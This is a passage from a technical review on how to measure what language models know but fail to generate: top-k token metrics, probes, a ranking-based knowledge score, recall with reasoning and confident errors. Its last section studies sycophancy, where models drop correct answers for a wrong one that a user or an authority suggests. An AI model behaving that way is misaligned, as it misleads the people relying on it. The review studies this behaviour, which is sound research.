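Measuring probability gives similar results. In the nine chat-trained models that Yeom and colleagues tested, the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of false answers, and the share was highest in the largest models. Llama 3.1 70B met this threshold in 780 of its 1,659 false answers, but most of the 780 started with a correct token and went wrong later. Only 170 of the 780, or 10.2% of all its false answers, started with a token that couldn't begin the correct answer. Across the nine models, this smaller share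 ranged from 2.9% to 10.2%.

When many answers begin with the same token, an exact match to that token in the top-k list is also weak evidence of which answer the model would give. Sok and colleagues counted how many different answers in each set of questions began with the same token. They then looked at questions where none of the model's own likely first tokens could begin the reference answer. If 2 to 20 answers shared the correct token, forcing the model to start with it raised accuracy 10 to 16 points above the best that any of the model's own candidates could achieve. If 21 or more answers shared it, the advantage was at most 1.6 points.

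In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) altered the final vector *h* so that the correct first token scored about as well as it does when the model succeeds. In eight models, that token then ranked first in 83% to 93% of failures, but the whole answer was correct in 31% to 38%.

### Comparable wrong answers

Even an exact match could be a plausible guess, so the ranks of comparable wrong answers matter too. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge in terms of whether the model scores correct answers above wrong ones.

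Ruscio and Thompson made such a comparison using 500 factual questions per model. For each failed question, they picked up to eight decoys, which were first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question, such as other people's birthplaces. With the logit lens, the correct token scored above every decoy in the middle layers in 23% to 42% of failures. With eight decoys, a random order would put the correct token first 11% of the time.

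They checked the chance level by training two probes, which are small programs, to pick the answer from the model's activations. One was trained on correct labels and the other on randomly assigned ones. The first picked the correct token in 27% to 31% of failures and the second in 10% to 15%. So the activations carried information about the particular answer, but in many fewer cases than Tao and colleagues' figures suggest. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the probe also succeeded on different sets of questions, and all three picked the correct token on the same question in only 10% to 16% of failures.

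These results concern earlier layers, so they don't show how often the correct token ranks above its decoys in the output when the model fails. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) ranks the first token of the correct answer among candidates of the same kind in the output. It calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the correct option when given the same question as multiple choice, and a gap if it doesn't.

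The output rank separated near misses from gaps with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.82. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen near miss has a better rank than a randomly chosen gap, with 0.5 meaning no relationship. A good rank among comparable answers therefore partly predicts the model's behaviour on another test. The average log probability of the model's own reply didn't provide the same information. Some near misses must be lucky guesses among the options, which would make the two groups harder to separate.

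A researcher can also estimate the Hits@k score expected by chance by keeping each question's top-k list but swapping its correct answer with one from another question of the same type. If the lists contain their own answers in 48% of cases and the swapped answers in 30%, then much of the original score reflects the type of answer, and only the 18-point difference is evidence about individual facts. The swapped answer must not be an accepted answer to the new question, and if the test uses a loose matching rule, the original and swapped answers should have similar lengths.

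This control requires only a second pass over the saved lists, with no extra model runs. It would be especially useful for Tao and colleagues' results, because a single baseline would include both accidental character matches and plausible guesses.

### Common names and competing spellings

Swapping answers doesn't fully correct for names that are common in the training text, as Seattle may be in sentences about Washington.

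Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a correction that compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability in the general context of the task:

$$\text{score}(a) = \ln\frac{p(a \mid \text{question})}{p(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

In the Washington example, a neutral prompt could be "One city in Washington state is". Suppose the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.70 and Olympia 0.08 after that prompt, but 0.62 and 0.28 after the question about the capital. Olympia becomes 3.5 times as probable while Seattle becomes slightly less probable, which suggests that the model connects Olympia with the word "capital". If Olympia had already had a probability of 0.30 after the neutral prompt, its place at rank 2 after the question would not be evidence of that connection.

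The correction can exaggerate the importance of rare tokens. A name whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand becomes ten times as likely but is still a very unlikely answer. Requiring a minimum probability keeps such names from ranking first. The correction also depends on the neutral prompt, and trying several would show how much.

Ruscio and Thompson measured a similar preference inside the model. They split each token's logit into a part that is the same for every question and a part specific to the question:

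$$z_v = \bar{h} \cdot u_v + (h - \bar{h}) \cdot u_v$$

Here *h* with a bar is the final vector averaged over all questions. The first part favoured the top-ranked wrong token over the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures, and it tended to be higher for tokens that are frequent in ordinary text. Frequency seems to influence which wrong answer comes first, but removing the direction associated with frequency from the final vector put the correct token first in only 2% to 5% of failures.

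Holtzman and colleagues designed their correction for a related problem, which they call surface form competition. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so each may rank below a single wrong answer. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The wrong token "Mos" ranked first with a probability of 0.312, ahead of "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), although all the correct forms together had 0.501.

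*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a limit on the effect of competition between wordings in multiple-choice questions. If all other text has less probability than the gap between the top two options, regrouping wordings cannot change which option wins. In the Washington example, the gap between Seattle and Olympia is 0.34 and everything else has 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to other spellings of Olympia, Olympia's total would be 0.38, below Seattle's 0.62. For Saint Basil's, the gap between "Mos" and "Saint" is only 0.068, so the other spellings could change the outcome, and they did.

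### Questions the model cannot know

Another control uses questions about facts the model can't have learned. A researcher can invent people or towns and assign each one an answer drawn at random from the answers to the real questions. The assigned answer can then appear in the top-k list only by accident or through guessing. Suppose the correct birthplace is in the top 5 for 45% of failed questions about real people, and the assigned birthplace is in the top 5 for 20% of questions about invented people. The 20% is a direct estimate of the guessing rate.

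The invented names need to resemble the real ones, because a model may guess a birthplace from a surname. If a name sounds Polish and the assigned birthplace is Nairobi, the control will underestimate how often guesses succeed. Assigning each invented name the birthplace of a real person with a similar name reduces this problem.

Allowing "unsure" as an answer would make it harder to compare invented entities with real ones. Tao and colleagues' prompt teaches the model to answer "unsure" to invented names by using one, Wernythedia, as its example. The lists for invented entities could then start with several spellings of "unsure", leaving fewer places for guesses than in the lists for real ones. Running both sets without that option and grading only false answers would avoid this.

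Questions can also ask about real events from after the end of a model's training data instead of invented facts. These questions have true answers, but some are predictable. A model may put the eventual winner of an election at rank 2 because that candidate was already leading in the polls, so these questions measure informed guessing as well as chance.

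## Correct answers that the model recognises but almost never generates

Hits@k evaluates one token at a time, but most answers are longer. *Inside-Out* ranks whole answers, once by scores from the model's output probabilities and once by scores from its activations. If the activation scores rank correct answers better than the probability scores do, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge. For some questions, the activation scores ranked the correct answer first even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

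### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The definition starts from one question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some wrong. Any method that gives each answer a number can serve as a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that score, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

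Here *S*(*q*, *a*) is the score of answer *a* to question *q*. The set Ω contains every pair of a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*, and the term after the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. A *K* of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Random scores would give about 0.5 on average.

Unlike accuracy, *K* doesn't depend on which answer a decoding rule picks. It also accounts for different wordings of the same answer, so a model that ranks "NYC" above "Paris" but "New York City" below it gets only partial credit.

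The researchers tested three scores based on the model's output. The first was the probability of the whole answer, and the second was the same probability normalised for length. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, and took the probability of the reply "correct" relative to "incorrect".

The score based on activations came from a linear probe, which turns an activation vector into a number between 0 and 1:

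$$S(q,a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

The vector *h* comes from one of the model's layers after the model has processed the question and the answer. Training leaves the model unchanged and sets only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so that correct answers to a separate set of questions score high and wrong answers score low.

### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's scores for six answers were:

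| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

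Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Probability ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in three pairs, because "Volvo" is more probable than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is more probable than none of them. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

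The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so using it as a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones. Its scores are useful here only for ranking the answers.

At a probability of 0.012, "Volvo" should appear about 12 times in 1,000 samples. The model did produce "Volvo", but it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses".

### A thousand attempts at each question

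The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three chat-trained models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four relations because each question has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. A spouse could be almost anyone, whereas a model guessing a country's capital has only about 200 candidates.

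For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared the answers with the reference. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidates.

In all 12 combinations of model and relation, *K* was significantly higher with the probe than with any output-based score. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative differences, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

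The comparison with answer probability is partly unfair. The model sampled the wrong candidates itself, while the reference answer is often in the set only because the researchers added it. Answer probability will rank an answer added this way low. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it plays no part in choosing the candidates, and it was also the best output-based score in every combination. Asking the model to check an answer instead of producing one therefore recovers some of the information that its answer probabilities miss.

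For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In about a sixth of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe ranked the reference answer, once added to the candidates, above every wrong one. For the rest, the model may not have stored the fact, or the probe may have missed it.

A stricter count, which also requires the reference answer to have a probability below 0.01, gives 7.2% rather than 9%. The extra condition can't explain the drop, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 or more would almost never be missing from 1,000 samples. The two counts probably differ in some other detail.

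Grading errors matter more for these figures than for *K*, because one wrong label can decide whether the correct answer ranks first. In a manual check of 1,080 gradings, the grader was over 99% accurate after reweighting to the full data, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most answers are obviously wrong. On manufacturer questions, about 9% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong.

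### Missing answers with high-ranking first tokens

Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer in 1,000 samples for only 44% of these questions, although its Hits@100 on popular DBpedia items was about 90%. The two results come from different questions, but they would be compatible even if the questions were the same.

A token can be in the top 100 and still rarely be sampled. Suppose the first token of the correct answer ranks 60th with a probability of 0.0005, and the model always completes the answer correctly after generating that token. There is still a 61% chance that none of 1,000 samples will contain the answer.

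The first token of a correct answer can also be fairly probable when the rest of the answer isn't. In the Volvo example, "BMW" has a probability of 0.761, which leaves at most 0.239 for answers that start with another token. The first token of "Volvo" has a probability of at least 0.012. At most 19 tokens that probable can share the remaining 0.239, so it ranks about 20th at worst. "Volvo Buses" starts with the same word, so it would probably count as a hit in a list of the top 50 tokens. But its length-normalised score is 0.001, which implies a probability of roughly one in a billion if the answer takes three tokens, or one in a million if it takes two.

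A researcher who looked only at the first token would conclude that the model could readily generate the reference answer. Greedy decoding from that token would probably produce "Volvo" instead, which is also acceptable here.

### Choosing among the samples

Hidden knowledge would be useful if a probe could pick the correct answer from a large set of samples. The researchers compared several ways of choosing, averaged over the three models:

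| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0 |
| Perfect judge choosing among the samples | 44.3 |

Selecting answers with the probe raises accuracy by 2.5 points over greedy decoding, but requires 1,000 samples per question. A perfect judge, which would pick a correct answer whenever one was sampled, would raise it by 23.1 points. So on about 21% of questions, the samples included a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher.

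Not all of those correct samples reflect knowledge. A model that generates 1,000 record label names may include the right one by luck, and the researchers suggest guessing as an explanation. The 44.3% is an upper limit on what selection can achieve with these samples, and it probably overstates how many of the facts the models know.

Adding the reference answer raises the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points, close to the 9% of questions on which the probe ranks an unsampled answer first. This method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answer. But it shows that better selection alone would not recover these answers, because the model has to produce them as candidates first.

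Gemma has the largest gap in *K* but benefits least from selection. The probe raises its accuracy from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama has the smallest gap, and its accuracy rises from 22.1% to 25.4%. This can happen because *K* averages over all pairs. If a correct answer moves from 50th to 5th among 100 candidates, *K* rises from about 0.5 to 0.96, but the selected answer is still wrong. The 40% average gap therefore poorly predicts how many more questions a model could answer.

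### What the probe may have learned

A probe might rank answers well because it has learned which ones look plausible, or which ones the model tends to write, rather than because it uses the model's knowledge of the fact.

Some earlier probes were tested on false statements that were easy to detect. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) re-examined an influential 2023 study that created false statements by random substitution. One example was "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a probe can reject because it is odd. They replicated the study's results, but found that probes had trouble generalising to more realistic errors written by a model.

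Their reproduction also shows the difference between classifying and ranking. Probes for the model OPT-6.7B averaged 71% accuracy on template sentences at the best layer. On sentences written by the model, the best accuracy was 64% with the usual cutoff of 0.5, but about 73% with a cutoff tuned on some of the data. The scores had shifted upward, so 0.5 was no longer a good cutoff, but they still partly separated true sentences from false ones.

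Other probes predict whether the model's own answer is right. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier that did this with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first output token. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, always predicting the more common outcome gave between 57% and 74%, depending on the model. Even a perfect classifier would identify the false answer without identifying the right one. It could also succeed by detecting difficult questions.

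*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. On ordinary test sets, this worked about as well as using the first model's own activations, except for one of three models on factual questions. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also helped predict the other's. On questions where they differed, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A model's activations do contain some information specific to that model, but much of a probe's success can come from features that any similar model would share.

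*Inside-Out* includes several safeguards against these problems:

- The ranking compares answers to the same question, so difficulty alone can't produce a high *K*.
- The wrong answers come from the model, which makes them more plausible than random substitutions.
- Each training question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding. The probe therefore can't succeed in training merely by recognising which questions the model knows.
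- The researchers removed test questions from the training set. For the questions about marriage, they also made sure that a person named in a training question was not the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

A probe could still do well in training by learning which answers the model is likely to write. The correct answers came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from sampling at a temperature of 2, so the correct answers were usually more probable. But a probe that relied on this would rank an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples near the bottom, and the real probe sometimes ranks such an answer first. Ranking answers by their probability never produced a new perfect ranking when the researchers added the reference answer.

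It is harder to rule out that the probe ranks real names higher whether or not they answer the question. Reference answers are names of real people and companies, while rare samples may include invented or garbled names. The swapped-answer control would test this by adding a real author's name from another question and counting how often the probe ranks it first. The 9% would be strong evidence of stored facts if this happened on 1% of questions, but not if it happened on 6%.

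Even a probe trained on good data may detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model produces some false answers through nearly the same internal steps as correct recall, because it strongly associates the subject with the wrong answer. Answering "BMW" to a question about the B58 looks like such an error. The probe ranked "BMW" low, but similar errors may explain some of the questions where it ranked a wrong sample above the correct answer.

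The study also used only one wording of each question, although its definition of knowledge averages over all wordings of the question. An answer that seems hidden with one wording may be easy to get with another.

### Encoded facts and facts that models can recall

Calderon and colleagues looked for hidden facts by changing the prompt. They measured what models write, not their logits or activations, so they could include commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study covers 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

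To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer first appears, an average of 116 words. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. To test whether the model knows the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the same answer in different words, and might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed the direction, and might ask which band played its first gig at that club.

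A model passes a test if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. It counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests with the article, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four tests without the article. The encoding tests always ran without reasoning, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored.

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, size mattered more for encoding than for recall. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

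The different pass rules account for some of the gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single test, whether or not the article is in the prompt, and the results are independent. It would count as having encoded 99% of the facts, because that requires passing only one of two tests, but as knowing only 66%, because that requires passing all four. Real results on related questions are not independent, so the effect must be smaller, but the percentages would be closer together if both measures used the same rule.

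Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The same rules apply to both groups, so neither comparison depends on the difference between the rules. The larger gap in recall suggests that rare facts are especially hard to retrieve once stored.

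The second comparison is between questions asked in their original direction and in reverse. Most models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any model. As with P(True), the models could recognise correct answers that they often failed to produce.

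The study has no logits, so a recall failure doesn't show where the correct answer ranked. If a model answers one of the four questions correctly in only four of eight replies, the fact counts as unknown, even though the correct answer may well have had rank 1 or 2. A fact also counts as unknown if the correct answer never appears.

Calderon and colleagues propose that facts described as hidden may instead depend on context. If so, when only a probe can find an answer under one prompt, the model might still generate it under a prompt closer to the original article. Testing this would require running both methods on the same facts and models.

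### How reasoning brings facts within reach

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that reasoning often helps models retrieve stored answers. Models are less likely to be deriving most of these answers from scratch, since the facts need no calculation or chain of deductions.

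In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that part of the gain came from extra computation. Meaningless filler also improved results, though never as much as real reasoning did. On one question set, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

To measure the effect of the reasoning's content, they extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and put the remaining facts in a new prompt with reasoning turned off. Adding these facts recovered most of the gain in coverage, and clearly more than adding filler of similar length did.

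One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the prompt contained only the list of earlier kings, the model also gave the correct answer without reasoning. When filler replaced the list, it named the seventh king. Birendra might have ranked very low in a top-k list taken straight after the question, but would probably have ranked first in one taken after the names of nine kings.

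The facts in the reasoning can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, 41.4% of replies were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false intermediate facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question. Keeping only replies whose reasoning included at least one fact and no false ones would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

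They conclude that reasoning can let a model reach answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. But with 100 samples per question, an answer with a probability of 1% would not appear about a third of the time. Some of these answers may be rare rather than unreachable, and 1,000 samples per question would turn up more of them with reasoning off.

Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they didn't need for mathematics or programming. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved recall.

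### Confident errors on known facts

"BMW" is clearly the most probable answer to the Volvo question, but many false answers come from steps at which several tokens are almost equally probable. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that some errors on known facts occur without such a near-tie, so checking for a small gap between the top tokens would not catch them all.

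They first selected questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and in five further samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then asked the same questions after a different introduction and kept those that the model now got wrong. In one introduction, the user wrote like a child who needed help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a test, with Bob giving the answers. Neither suggested a particular wrong answer.

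They measured certainty with the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers mostly have the same meaning. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated correct answers from errors, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the cutoff, so these errors looked as certain as typical correct answers.

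Chat training made the model more certain of its errors. With the child's introduction, about 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the chat-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more.

In the story about Alice and Bob, Alice is the smarter student and Bob only needs to pass, so a wrong answer may fit his role. This makes the story a less convincing test of knowledge than the child's introduction, which has no such character and still produced confident errors. The confident errors under the two introductions also overlapped far more than chance would explain. For the chat-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36% when confidence was measured by first-token probability, compared with 8% for random selections of errors.

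These errors limit what sampling can recover. If the false token has a probability of 0.9, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes the correct token even if it has rank 2. None of the three certainty measures includes the correct token's rank, so finding out whether it stays near the top during a confident error also requires recording the top-k list.

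## When a user or a prompt suggests a wrong answer

The effect of a suggestion is easier to isolate than the cause of an error like "BMW" in the Volvo B58 question, because a researcher can delete the suggestion, ask again and compare the two top-k lists. Studies of sycophancy usually do this with multiple-choice questions. A flip occurs when the model answers correctly without the suggestion but gives the suggested wrong answer with it.

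After a flip, the correct option will almost always be in the top-k list, because the question's format puts all the option letters there. The useful comparison is therefore with the wrong options that nobody suggested. If the correct option outranks them, the scores still separate it from other plausible answers. Otherwise, its place in the list may reflect only the format.

### Questions the model already answers correctly

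The comparison needs questions that the model gets right when nobody suggests an answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues tested seven models of similar size on MMLU questions, with the user stating a belief in one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates appear to cover all questions, including those the models would get wrong without the suggestion.

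A model that picked letters at random would match the user's answer 25% of the time, and a user can't lead a model away from a correct answer it doesn't have. The detailed results allow a rough check because they list how often each model gave the correct answer, the user's answer or one of the two other wrong answers. The table shows these results for users who claimed to be experts. Its last column is calculated from the other figures.

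| Model | Correct (%) | Agrees with user (%) | Other wrong answer (%) | Correct share of answers that disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.6 | 39.5 | 10.9 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 45.8 | 11.0 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 61.9 | 9.8 | 74 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 15.3 | 77.8 | 6.9 | 69 |
| OPT 6.7B | 12.2 | 64.3 | 23.6 | 34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 13.2 | 58.5 | 28.3 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 3.7 | 88.1 | 8.2 | 31 |

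A model that rejected the user's letter and guessed among the other three would be correct 33% of the time. OPT, Pythia and Falcon did no better. Falcon agreed with the user on 88% of questions, but these figures are no evidence that it knew the answers. The top four models clearly preferred the correct option to the other two the user hadn't suggested, but this result covers only the questions on which they rejected the user's letter, which are probably the ones they knew best.

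Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, filtered much more strictly. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects. They kept only those that the model answered correctly and on which it still chose the correct answer after they swapped that answer's letter or text with that of each wrong option. This removed questions on which the model just favoured a letter. They then tried all three wrong options as the user's opinion and kept the one that shifted the model most.

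Llama 3.1 8B ranked the suggested option above the correct one in response to at least one of the three opinions on 32.8% of the filtered questions. In the earlier study, the same model agreed with 46% to 49% of users who stated a level of expertise, even though each user suggested only one wrong option. Trying three options should have raised the rate, so the filter probably explains most of the difference, though the subjects and prompts also differed.

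Filtering the questions can also make the results unclear. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a wrong hint from a physician to questions from the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. They describe these as results for questions that the models answered correctly without a hint. Accuracy without a hint should then be 100%, but they give it as roughly 60%. Llama lost 85% of its correct answers if the 15% refers to the filtered questions, and about three quarters if it refers to all of them.

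### Promotion and suppression

On a question that passes the filter, the correct option starts at rank 1. If a suggestion raises only the suggested option above it, the correct option drops to rank 2. If the suggestion instead lowers the correct option, that option can also fall below options that weren't suggested.

The invented logits for Washington show the difference. Both versions in this table start from the same run without a suggestion, and the probabilities are calculated over only these four cities.

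| City | Logit without suggestion | Logit if Seattle rises by 2.8 | Probability | Logit if Olympia falls by 2.8 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| Seattle | 4.0 | 6.8 | 0.66 | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| Tacoma | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Spokane | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 0.19 |

In both versions, the model switches to Seattle, the push is 2.8, and Olympia trails Seattle by 0.8. Any measurement that uses only the correct and suggested answers therefore gives the same result for both versions. But Olympia ranks second in the version where Seattle rises and last in the version where Olympia falls.

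Real results can be compared with these two cases. If the order of the three remaining options were random after a flip, the correct one would be second on a third of the questions. If suggestions only promoted the suggested option, the correct one would be second on all of them. Even a result of 100% would be unsurprising, because the filter selects questions on which the correct option was already ahead of the other two. It would mean that the model still ranked the correct option above those two after the suggestion, with the suggested option now first.

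### What the studies measured after a flip

The published results leave this comparison mostly open. Yao and colleagues compute both the lead and the push from two letters, the model's original answer and the suggested one. They mention that a suggestion sometimes moves the model to a third option, but call such cases rare and treat them as background drift. So after a suggestion, the top-ranked option is nearly always the correct one or the suggested one, but these results don't show which option ranks second after a flip.

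Joswin and colleagues likewise track only the correct option and the hinted one, as do Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also rescale their scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences are.

Chen and colleagues come closest to making the necessary comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, they plot the probability of the correct option, the suggested option and the average for the other two at every layer, with and without the opinion. With the opinion, the suggested option's probability rises sharply in the later layers. They don't discuss how the correct option's final probability compares with the average for the other two, and they don't report the final values as numbers.

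Averaging the two remaining options can also mislead. Suppose the suggested option has a probability of 0.63, the correct one 0.15 and the others 0.20 and 0.02. The correct option is above the others' average of 0.11 but ranks third. Counting how often the correct option ranks second would avoid this problem. Anyone who has saved the logits for the four answer letters can do this without running the model again.

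The readings are reliable enough for such a count. In Yao and colleagues' check, the written letter nearly always matched the letter with the highest logit. The two matched slightly less often for the base version of Llama 3.1, at 97.7% on one dataset, mostly because of ties. Models named a letter only to argue against it on at most 0.2% of rows with a single question and answer.

### How much comes from naming the answer

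Yao and colleagues' neutral line, which lists an option without recommending it, shows how much of a suggestion's effect comes from naming the letter. On MMLU, the line had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the option was correct, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user insisting on the answer, which was the strongest suggestion they tested.

In base models, a claim by a stranger who is almost always wrong had about the same effect as the neutral line. A professor's claim or the user's own opinion added about one logit. Chat training raised the added amount to between two and four logits in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama 3.1 models.

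Comparing the correct option with the two unsuggested wrong options is fairer than comparing it with the suggested one, because the suggestion names neither the correct option nor those two. A further control could neutrally name one of the unsuggested wrong options in the same prompt. If that option then ranked above the correct one, the correct option's lead over it must have been small.

However, a user can flip an answer without naming the wrong option. Chen and colleagues had another model describe the wrong options without using any of their important words. For example, the user might describe the lightest and most abundant element instead of saying "hydrogen". In all three models, these descriptions flipped the answers to a larger share of questions than opinions that named a letter did.

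The same study includes trivia questions without lettered options. For these, Chen and colleagues took the suggested answer from the model's own alternatives, found by beam search, and kept only pairs with different first tokens. The model therefore already gave the suggested answers fairly high probability. Rank 2 would mean less here than in a multiple-choice test, since the two answers may have been close in probability before the user said anything. Control answers for these questions should come from the same beam search, or the correct answer will outrank them too easily.

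### Who makes the suggestion

Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise hardly affected how often models agreed with the user. In six of the seven models, agreement differed by less than 5 points between self-described beginner, intermediate and advanced users, and in Pythia it was 7 points higher for advanced users than for beginners. By contrast, Joswin and colleagues found that a hint's effect rose steeply with the expertise of its source. A first-year medical student's hint had little effect, while a physician's identical hint caused the large drops in accuracy.

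Joswin and colleagues offer several explanations. Their sources held recognised positions in medicine and commented on medical questions, whereas Wang and colleagues described general skill levels. Also, in one study the user claimed the expertise ("I am a professor"), which anyone can do, while in the other the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else.

Wang and colleagues' results support the last explanation. When they described the source in the third person, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with beginners on 23.9% of questions and with advanced sources on 35.3%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 23.5% and 34.1%. In the first person, both models agreed slightly less with advanced users than with beginners. But Falcon agreed less with advanced sources in the third person too.

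Yao and colleagues also found that the source of a suggestion matters, but a user who insisted on an answer usually moved the model further than a professor did. This hierarchy was already present in base models. The researchers chose ten comparisons between suggestions and checked whether each had the same direction in a base model and its released version, which it did in 196 of 200 cases.

Chat training also increases the original leads, so chat models can flip less often than their base versions under the same push. The typical lead over the second-ranked letter was about 2 to 20 times larger after training, depending on the model and dataset.

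### Whether the model settles on the truth first

Researchers disagree about how a suggested wrong answer affects the model's computation before it produces the top-k list. Some think the model reaches the correct answer in its middle layers and the suggestion overrides it later. Others think the suggestion takes effect before the model has reached any answer and changes which one it retrieves.

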